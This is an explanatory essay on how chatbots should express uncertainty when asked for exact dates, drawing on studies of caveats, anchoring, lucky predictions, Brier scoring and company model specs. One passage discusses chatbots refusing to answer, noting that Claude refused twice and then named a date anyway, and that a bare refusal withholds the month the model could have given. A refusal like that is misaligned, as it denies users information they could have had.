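The models were much more consistent about stating conditions for particular treatments. Of 541 answers that mentioned one of three benzodiazepines (sedatives that can cause dependence) for generalised anxiety, 539 included a warning about dependence, a time limit, or a statement that the drug wasn't a first choice. On the questions in *Wrong with Confidence*, by contrast, models rarely stated the assumptions behind their answers. A likely reason is that medical texts usually mention these conditions alongside the drugs, so the models learned them together, whereas most dates appear without similar conditions.

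Flathers and colleagues studied only mental-health questions, so their figures don't show how often models add a caveat to a deadline. They also didn't test whether patients followed the warnings.

### Warnings that make checking easier

Specific warnings seem more promising than general ones. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which telling people where an AI system tends to fail helped them detect errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task. A comparable caveat for the form might be "this deadline changes every year, and my information may be from last year". It gives the user a reason to doubt this particular date and suggests what to look for.

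Links to sources also help, probably because they make checking easier. In the deadline example, a link to the official page might reduce the effort of checking from 20 to 2. The expected loss if everyone checked would fall by the same amount, but the larger benefit would come from users who check only because it is easy. If the link raised the share who check from 20% to 50%, the expected loss would fall from 324 to 201.

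Blanchard and colleagues report that explanations without sources, by contrast, can make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. A paragraph on why 30 April is the usual deadline could make the date seem well supported without making it easier to verify.

None of these studies varied the kind of content within one experiment, for instance by comparing dates with medical advice. People may already know that chatbots are unreliable about some things and check those more carefully, but the review found no study that tested this.

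### Can a warning undo an anchor?

A date can affect people who don't act on it. People's estimates move towards a number they have just seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) reported five studies in which uninformative numbers influenced people's judgments, even though nobody had asked them to compare the number with the answer. The numbers had this effect as long as people paid enough attention to them.

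Researchers often measure the effect with an index:

anchoring index = difference between two groups' median estimates / difference between the numbers they saw.

Suppose we ask one group whether the library will reopen before or after 1 June, and another whether it will reopen before or after 21 June. Everyone then estimates the reopening date. If the groups' median estimates are ten days apart, the index is 10 / 20 = 0.5. A typical figure for people is about 0.49, according to *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a study of psychological effects in language models.

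Epley and Gilovich argued in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (2005) that whether a warning reduces this effect depends on where the number comes from. Someone asked for the freezing point of vodka may start from the freezing point of water, knowing it is too high, and adjust downwards until the answer seems plausible. Adjusting takes effort, so a warning might lead them to adjust further.

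A number supplied by somebody else seems to affect people's estimates differently from one they think of themselves. One question asked whether the telephone was invented before or after 1920, and then in which year. One explanation is that people considering 1920 tend to think of facts that fit that date, and these facts then influence their estimate. They don't notice this happening, so a warning gives them little to correct. In an experiment with 48 people, a warning led to larger adjustments from starting points people had thought of themselves, but not from supplied numbers.

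A chatbot's date is a number supplied to the reader, so on this account adding "I'm not certain" shouldn't do much to stop the date from acting as an anchor. The telephone question is also about a date, but it asks for a year in the past.

Later studies cast doubt on the part of the theory that favours warnings. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two attempts to repeat a closely related experiment from 2006. One failed, and its researchers reported evidence against the idea that a warning increases adjustment from people's own starting points. The other had mixed results. If warnings don't reliably work even when people come up with the starting point themselves, they seem less likely to work for a date supplied by a chatbot.

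*The effect of accuracy motivation on anchoring and adjustment* gives a more hopeful explanation of why people stay close to supplied numbers. They often don't know which way to adjust, and may even worry that they have already moved too far. When people did know the direction, those with a stronger reason to be accurate moved further from the number, whether they had come up with it themselves or been given it.

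"10 June at the earliest, and building work usually overruns" might help readers adjust because it indicates that the real date is likely to be later, unlike "10 June, but this could change". This is an extrapolation, because the studies changed how motivated people were and how much they knew about which way to adjust, but didn't test caveats from an adviser.

Anchoring is also hard to distinguish from sensible use of advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), people made estimates from pathology images, saw an AI system's estimate, and could then revise their own. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate (0.51). The paper describes this as moderate anchoring, but moving halfway is reasonable if the system is about as accurate as the person.

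An experiment on dates would need to make the date uninformative. Researchers could show some people "10 June", then tell them that the chatbot had confused two libraries and had no information about the one in question. If their estimates were still closer to 10 June than those of people who had never seen the date, the correction would have failed to remove the anchor. An ordinary hedge is weaker than that correction because it leaves the date as the best guess, so readers are right to give the date some weight.

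Language models respond to anchors more extremely than people do. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, the median index was exactly 0 when a model answered general-knowledge questions, because it gave the answer it knew. For questions about invented quantities, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model more or less repeated the number in the prompt. The paper notes that this may not be a bias, because that number was the only information available.

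### When people repeat the date without the caveat

If a date has appeared online, another chatbot may find it and little other evidence. The experiment with invented quantities suggests that the chatbot might then repeat the date almost unchanged. Whether it would also repeat the caveat depends partly on whether the caveat still appears with the date.

The headlines about Grok's forecast of the strike on Iran left out its caveats, so people who saw only a headline on social media couldn't have known about them.

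This is one news story, and journalists had an unusual reason to leave out the doubts, since the predicted date had just proved correct. It doesn't show how often people drop caveats from ordinary answers. But a caveat is easy to drop, because "28 February" is still a complete answer without it. If each person who passed on a date had a 70% chance of keeping the caveat, it would remain after three retellings about 34% of the time (0.7³).

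A less specific answer is harder to distort in this way. Leaving words out can't turn "late February or early March" into "28 February", because someone would have to add the date. Retellings can still get a range wrong, as when Al Bawaba reported that the other three chatbots had all pointed to 5–15 March. Even so, a less specific answer should protect against this kind of harm better than a hedge does, although this is inferred from how the sentences work, not from an experiment.

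The person who asked may drop the caveat too. In their analysis of mental-health answers, Flathers and colleagues considered how users might skim. If a model recommended a treatment for one purpose and advised against it for another, they grouped it with the treatments the model hadn't advised against, partly because a user skimming the text might notice only the recommendation. Similarly, someone who skims a long answer about a deadline may write only "30 April" in their calendar, without the caveat.

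Putting the caveat next to the date might help, because "Around 30 April (check the official site)" is easier to copy whole than a date followed three paragraphs later by a warning. But a reader who adds the date to a calendar still has to choose a particular day.

### When a lucky date earns trust

People who are paying attention eventually notice that a date was wrong, but a date that was right by luck can do harm later by making the next date more believable.

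Powdthavee and Riyanto (2015), in *Would you Pay for Transparently Useless Advice?*, found that people would pay for worthless predictions of fair coin flips after a short run of correct ones. According to the New Statesman, people whose first prediction had been correct were three times as likely to buy the second as people whose first had been wrong. The chance of buying rose from 15% to 40% after four correct predictions in a row.

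The experiment is similar in one respect to the exercise in which four chatbots named eight different days for the strike. With enough different guesses, somebody is likely to see a correct one. Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang (2024), in *When Transparency Fails*, describe how they arranged this in a later version with 750 students in Singapore:

1. Each student received five sealed envelopes, each with a prediction for one coin flip.
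2. For the first flip, half of the students in a session had "heads" and half had "tails", so about half were bound to have a correct prediction.
3. The researchers split each half again for the second flip, and continued in the same way. After four flips, about one student in 16 would have seen four correct predictions.
4. Before each flip, students could pay 10 of their 300 points to open the envelope and then place a bet. Those who didn't pay could open it afterwards for free.

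Forty-four students saw four correct predictions in a row, close to the 47 expected by chance. Each student saw only their own envelopes, much as someone who uses one chatbot sees only that chatbot's forecasts.

Some of the students also saw a diagram of how the researchers had distributed the predictions. After a run of correct predictions, they were significantly less willing to pay than students who hadn't seen it. This is the best evidence here that a warning given before the outcome can reduce the effect of a lucky correct prediction.

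The diagram did much more than an ordinary caveat, though, because it showed students that the predictions were random and why some of them would see a streak anyway. Even an excellent forecaster could write "I can't predict the exact day with certainty", so that caveat doesn't rule out real skill. A closer equivalent would be "four chatbots have named eight days between them, so one of them may well be right by chance", but a chatbot usually has no way to know what the others have answered.

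Full disclosure had a much weaker effect when students gave the 10 points to charity instead of giving them to the researchers. Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that some students saw the donation as a good deed that might keep their luck going. That may have little to do with chatbots, but the result shows that people can still want a prediction after a streak even when they know it is random.

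*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model's track record affects its persuasiveness. People answered difficult two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a model that argued for one of the answers. The model was right in all of the first four conversations, half of them, or none. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded people in the fifth.

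When people learned the correct answer after every conversation, they followed consistently right models 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the right models 38% of the time and the wrong ones 48% of the time. They couldn't tell from the conversation alone which kind of model they were using.

A good record also made people vulnerable in the first experiment, where models that had been right four times could still persuade them of a false answer in the fifth conversation. But people's trust generally started high and fell when they saw errors, rather than growing with each success. If the same is true of dates, a date that is right by luck may help a chatbot's reputation less than a visibly wrong one hurts it.

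Incorrect forecasts are less visible than correct ones. Participants in the feedback experiments saw the result of every conversation, while readers of the headlines about Grok heard mainly about the one correct forecast.

A caveat may make this problem worse. Teigen and Juanchich found that people rated a wrong estimate as more correct when the speaker had said he wasn't certain. If readers excuse a hedged date when it is wrong, and newspapers leave out the hedge when it is right, the chatbot's record would look better than if it had stated every date flatly.

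## How should a model answer when asked for an exact date?

Suppose someone asks a model for the exact day the library will reopen. The model gives 10 June a 12% chance, the week of 8 June 45%, and June as a whole 80%. It could refuse to name a day, name one flatly, name one with a verbal caveat, give a wider window, or list the probabilities.

| Reply | Chance that it is true | What a reader can do with it |
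|---|---|---|
| "I don't know which day it will reopen." | True if the model doesn't know | Ask somebody else |
| "It will reopen on 10 June." | 12% | Plan for one day, which is probably wrong |
| "It's probably 10 June, but that could change." | 12% for the date | Use 10 June as a best guess of unknown quality |
| "It will reopen in June." | 80% | Plan for the month, with no reason to prefer any day |
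| "10 June 12%, the week of 8 June 45%, June 80%." | One outcome can't settle it | Compare the risk of planning around the day, the week or the month |

A model that doesn't know the date can safely say "I don't know", but "nobody can know" is a claim about other people, and the council may already have picked a date. Claude seems to have made this mistake about the strike on Iran. "That could change" is also misleading, because it suggests that somebody has set 10 June as the date and might move it. The model is only guessing, so "That's my best guess" would be more accurate. The wider window has to be the month, because stating the week without a caveat would still be wrong more often than right.

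The person asking may not need the exact day. Someone who has to use the library on 20 June needs the probability that it will have reopened by then, which none of the five replies gives. If the probability outside the week of 8 June is spread evenly over the rest of the month, the library has about a 65% chance of reopening in the first 20 days of June, plus any chance that it reopens before June. A model could give this more useful number after a follow-up question about what the date is for.

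### Scoring a stated probability

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how far a stated probability was from what happened. For a single yes-or-no event,

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and somebody who always says 50% always scores 0.25.

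Suppose the model says it is 90% sure of 10 June. It scores 0.01 if the library opens that day and 0.81 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 12%, the expected score is

0.12 × 0.01 + 0.88 × 0.81 ≈ 0.71.

If the model says 12%, the expected score is

0.12 × 0.7744 + 0.88 × 0.0144 ≈ 0.11.

For a true chance *p* and a stated chance *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term comes from the event's uncertainty, and the model can't reduce it without learning more. The second term is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. If the true chance is 12%, stating 90% adds 0.78², or about 0.61.

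The same formula shows that a model stating a date without a caveat incurs a much smaller penalty for overclaiming if it gives the month instead of the day. If a reader takes "It will reopen on 10 June" as a claim of 100% confidence, the penalty is 0.88², or 0.77. For "It will reopen in June", it is only 0.2², or 0.04.

The score is worse at showing that a model knows something about a particular day. A model that gave 10 June no chance would score 0.12 on average, hardly worse than the 0.106 it would get by giving the correct probability. Asking about the month as well would make the difference clear, because a model that gave June no chance would score 0.80 on average, compared with 0.16 for one that gave it 80%.

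"Probably 10 June" can't be scored, because it contains no number to compare with the outcome. Someone has to assign a number, and people disagree on which. The five people who rated "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" put its confidence between 45 and 65 out of 100. If a model used that wording about 10 June, its expected score would be 0.21 at the lowest rating and 0.39 at the highest. A developer could publish a number for each phrase, but most users would never see the list.

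### When is it reasonable to refuse?

The case for refusing is strongest when the model has no evidence about the day. If it gave June an 80% chance and had no reason to prefer any date in the month, each day would have a chance of about 2.7%. Naming the 10th would then be an arbitrary choice that readers would mistake for information. DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays for Adam Kalai look similarly arbitrary. In the library example, the model has some evidence about the day, because 10 June has more than four times the chance of an average day in June.

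When a model can give the month of an event but not the day, refusing to answer leaves out the month too. A reader told only "I can't know that" may think October is as likely as June. The natural reply is to give the month and decline to give the day, as in "I can't narrow it down beyond June". People who defend refusal as the honest choice can accept that answer, because it invents nothing.

A model has a further reason to refuse when the question is about a military strike. Headlines reported Grok's date without its caveats, and journalists can't do that with a reply that contains no date. But Claude refused twice in the same exercise and still ended up naming a weekend. If a model refuses and then gives a date after another prompt or two, the refusal protects nobody, and it may make the date look like something the model had been holding back.

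### Is it better to be clear and imprecise?

Jiang and colleagues preferred coarse claims because phrases like "I guess" are ambiguous. That is a strong argument against answering "probably 10 June", but a weaker one against "10 June, about 12%", which is at least clear.

Gregory Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, objects to imprecision in general. If a speaker's best guess is 0.37, replacing it with "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely" removes information, however unsure the speaker is. It can also be ambiguous, since "roughly 1000" may mean that the speaker is unsure of the last three digits or of all four. The loss gets worse when other people use the figure in their own calculations. In Lewis's example, rounding a 12% risk of famine in South Sudan to 10% puts an error of one sixth into every later calculation that multiplies by it.

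A defender of coarse answers can reply that most people who ask about a library won't use the answer in a calculation, and that precise figures are only worth keeping if they contain real information, which a language model's often don't. Whether the second reply holds depends on the model. If its repeated answers scatter over the whole year, as ChatGPT's did for Mark Bils, the day it gives is noise. But a model that has read that the builders expect to finish on 9 June leaves out useful information if it gives only the month.

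### The forecasters' case for numbers

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies why some people forecast better than others, has long argued for numerical probabilities. *Superforecasting*, his book with Dan Gardner, describes how the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in 1961 that a CIA plan to overthrow Fidel Castro had a "fair chance" of success. The person who wrote those words later said he had meant about 25%, but Kennedy took them as more encouraging and approved the plan, which led to the failed Bay of Pigs invasion. Kennedy might have approved it after hearing "25%" too, but he would have known what his advisers thought.

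Tetlock also argues that someone who says an attack "may" come on 28 February can claim credit if it does and deny having made a mistake if it doesn't. If they give a probability instead, such as 12%, they build up a record over many forecasts and can learn from it. Weather forecasters are well calibrated partly because they get this kind of feedback every day.

The usual objection to giving a number is that it sounds more exact than the thinking behind it. Lewis imagines a critic responding to an off-the-cuff estimate with "Sure, Nostradamus – 12% exactly". The objection is more serious for chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4's percentages were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, but its wording did this well when researchers told it to hedge. A developer who made that model give percentages instead would have lost a useful signal. Users also disagreed about what "85%"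 meant.

Forecasters can answer that numbers make such failures visible. Researchers could compare the percentages with the right answers, which is how they found that the percentages were useless. If the dates a model calls 90% likely are right 60% of the time, the developer can correct for it. But this helps the developer more than the user, who asks about one library and sees one outcome. The correction also requires many questions with known answers, which are easy to find for birthdays but hard to find for wars.

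### Saying how easily the estimate would change

Lewis wants speakers to keep the precise estimate and add its *resilience*, meaning how far they would expect it to move if they learned or thought more. They can do this by adding a range, such as estimating Alice's height at 165 cm with a 95% range of 130 to 190 cm. They can also compare the estimate with a better one. For example, a speaker might put the chance of famine at 12% and add that five more hours of work would probably move it by six points, or guess what a group of expert forecasters would say.

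A single probability doesn't show whether the uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric, but its resilience does. Lewis is 50% sure that a coin will land heads, and further research won't change that. He might also be 50% sure that it is before noon in a place he has never heard of, but he could look that up online in a few seconds.

The library and the strike differ in the same way. Suppose a model gave a 12% chance to one particular day for each. For the library, the council's website may give the date, so a quick check could move the estimate almost to 0% or 100%. If the 12% is right, the jump to 100% should happen 12% of the time, and the average size of the move is

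0.12 × 88 + 0.88 × 12 ≈ 21 percentage points.

For the strike, another hour of reading public news might move the figure by two or three points. The person asking about the library should check the website, while the person worried about the strike would do better to stop searching and prepare for several dates. Neither can learn this from "12%" alone. If the model answers the library question with "12%, but the council's website should settle it", the person knows where to look, and the answer is no longer than many of the caveats chatbots already write.

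Lewis considers two objections to keeping the exact figure. The first is that the extra precision is worthless because nobody can tell 12% from 10%. He cites two papers on how rounding affects forecasters' Brier scores. Rounding into seven bins made everyone's scores significantly worse. Rounding to the nearest 10% significantly hurt only the superforecasters, an unusually accurate group, and rounding to the nearest 5% didn't significantly hurt even them. Lewis thinks the remaining losses were real but too small to detect, because if forecasts contain any information, rounding shouldn't improve them. He also points out that superforecasters often give figures like 12%. If the last digit were noise, this would be one of the few things they did worse than ordinary forecasters.

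The second objection is that the benefit is too small to matter. Rounding 12% to 10% adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score, but it can change a decision. Suppose a ticket for 10 June costs 11, and being there for the reopening is worth 100. The ticket is just worth buying at 12% but not at 10%. Lewis says that if a decision is that sensitive, the estimate deserves more work. If more work is impossible, the unrounded figure is still slightly better to act on.

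Lewis perhaps oversells exact figures when he says that rounding percentages to the nearest 10% loses half the information. Rounding does lose half the bits (3.3 out of 6.6), but a commenter pointed out, and Lewis agreed, that the first half is much more useful than the second. For a date, nearly all the useful information is in knowing that the chance is around 10% rather than around 90%.

Another commenter worried that qualifying every probability this way would make public writing clumsy. Lewis still favours it for important numbers but accepts that it would be silly for trivial ones. Somebody going into town can say "back in quarter of an hour-ish". A chatbot would need the same judgment, since an answer about opening hours doesn't need a paragraph on how the estimate might change.

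A harder problem is that a language model may misjudge how resilient its estimate is. A model whose 99% ranges contain the truth 65% of the time may be just as wrong about how far further checking would move its estimate. A developer can test this quite easily, without waiting for the event. The model gives an estimate and predicts how far an hour of searching would change it, then does the search and gives a new estimate. The model also needs to say which check it means, because thinking for longer, reading the council's website and asking an expert could each move the figure by a different amount.

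### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish long documents on how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (PDF edition dated January 2026) covers uncertainty in more detail. Anthropic wants Claude to acknowledge uncertainty when it is relevant and to avoid conveying "more or less confidence than it actually has". A model that answers "10 June" without a caveat, when it gives that date a 12% chance, would clearly fail this test.

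Anthropic also warns against too much caution. It doesn't want unnecessary caveats or a "wishy-washy response", and it tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. It calls deliberately vague answers "epistemic cowardice" when they are meant to avoid controversy or placate someone. That objection doesn't apply to a model that answers "June" rather than "10 June" because the evidence doesn't establish the day.

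The document's passages on honesty and helpfulness don't say when Claude should name a day and when it should give only the month. The closest guidance is in Anthropic's list of faults, which includes giving a "watered-down version of the task without telling the user why". A month is less than the user asked for if they wanted a day, so by that standard Claude could answer "June" but should add that it can't be more exact. The automatic coarsening systems would fail the same standard if they made claims vaguer without telling the reader.

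OpenAI updated its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the new version says models should be transparent about what they know and do not know. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance because it thinks the form of an answer should depend on the user's preferences. Neither report mentions a rule about hedging or how specific an answer should be.

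*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* records that an earlier version of the spec listed "Express uncertainty" among its rules. It was only a guideline, a weak default that the context of a conversation could override. "Do not lie" was a stronger, user-level rule, which a user had to override explicitly. A demand to know "exactly what day" might therefore have led the model to drop its caveat, but not to claim falsely that it knew the date.

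The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives more guidance on requests that people might regret. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* quotes a passage in which OpenAI asks the model to consider how a user might respond to consequences they overlooked, but not to treat its prediction of their decision as the decision itself. Applied to a date, this seems to favour warning the user that 10 June is a guess, then giving it anyway if they still want it. Infobae describes a similar example about comparing job offers, where the model may use priorities the person mentioned earlier if it states those assumptions and lets the person correct them. A model that decided a user really wanted to know whether the library would be open by 20 June could likewise state that assumption and let the user correct it.

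These documents describe what the companies are aiming for. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution, and OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that OpenAI uses to measure how closely its models follow the spec.

### Helping readers check the answer

The reader has to decide what to do with a model's reply however it is worded, and a date may be one of dozens of claims in a long answer. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an interface to help people find the doubtful parts and act on them.

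In the first part of one study, 12 regular users of language models read biographies and explanations written by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, highlighted anything that seemed uncertain and explained why. Exact dates, numbers and names often made them suspicious, partly because they expected models to invent such details. Vague wording also made them suspicious. Exact numbers made human advisers sound more confident in other experiments, but these readers were looking for errors, and a confident tone doesn't reassure people who think the speaker makes things up.

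When readers doubted an exact date or name, they usually wanted to search the web, because it was quick. For a vague statement, they tended to prefer asking the model to explain itself. An exact date therefore has one advantage over a vague period, because a suspicious reader knows what to look up.

U-Lens highlights doubtful words, sentences and passages in the answer, as well as claims that don't fit together. A panel beside the text ranks them, and clicking on one opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests a next step, such as a web search. For words, sentences and passages, the ranking uses

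priority = 1 − estimated probability that the claim is supported.

The estimate comes from a statistical model that uses signals recorded while Qwen3-8B was writing, such as the probabilities of its words. Another language model used web searches to check 7,059 pieces of text from 150 answers. The researchers developed the statistical model on 120 of those answers and tested it on the other 30.

In the main test, 18 people aged 18 to 26 imagined they were preparing background material for a teammate. Each person worked through one answer with U-Lens and another with a simpler display that labelled each sentence's support as low, medium or high. They could make only five checks per answer, such as opening a Wikipedia page or asking a model.

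| Result | U-Lens | Sentence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 22.3 minutes | 28.8 minutes |
| Checks spent on claims with no error (out of 5) | 0.13 | 1.75 |
| Correct judgments after checking | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Quality of the final note to the teammate (out of 5) | 3.59 | 2.75 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in correct judgments. U-Lens helped people use their checks on claims that were wrong, but the study doesn't establish that they became better at recognising errors in the claims they checked. They also reported less mental effort. They followed the main recommended action in only 43 of 90 checks, so they weren't simply doing as they were told.

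U-Lens used the same statistical model as the other display, but it also marked smaller pieces of text, ranked them and added explanations, so it is not entirely clear which of these differences helped. Nobody used an ordinary chat window without labels, so the size of the benefit over a normal chatbot is unknown. The researchers also left out answers with almost no errors, where a tool for finding errors would show less benefit.

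Six participants said that U-Lens's highlighting broke up their reading or narrowed their attention, and one said there was "no way" they would check a sentence it hadn't marked. If a model wrote a wrong date with high confidence, U-Lens could give it a low priority and readers could miss the error.

Mei and colleagues tested settled facts that participants could check on Wikipedia. In the library example, highlighting "10 June" and suggesting a search would lead the reader to the council's announcement, if there is one. If a model forecast the date of a strike, U-Lens could still mark the day as doubtful, but a web search couldn't confirm it.
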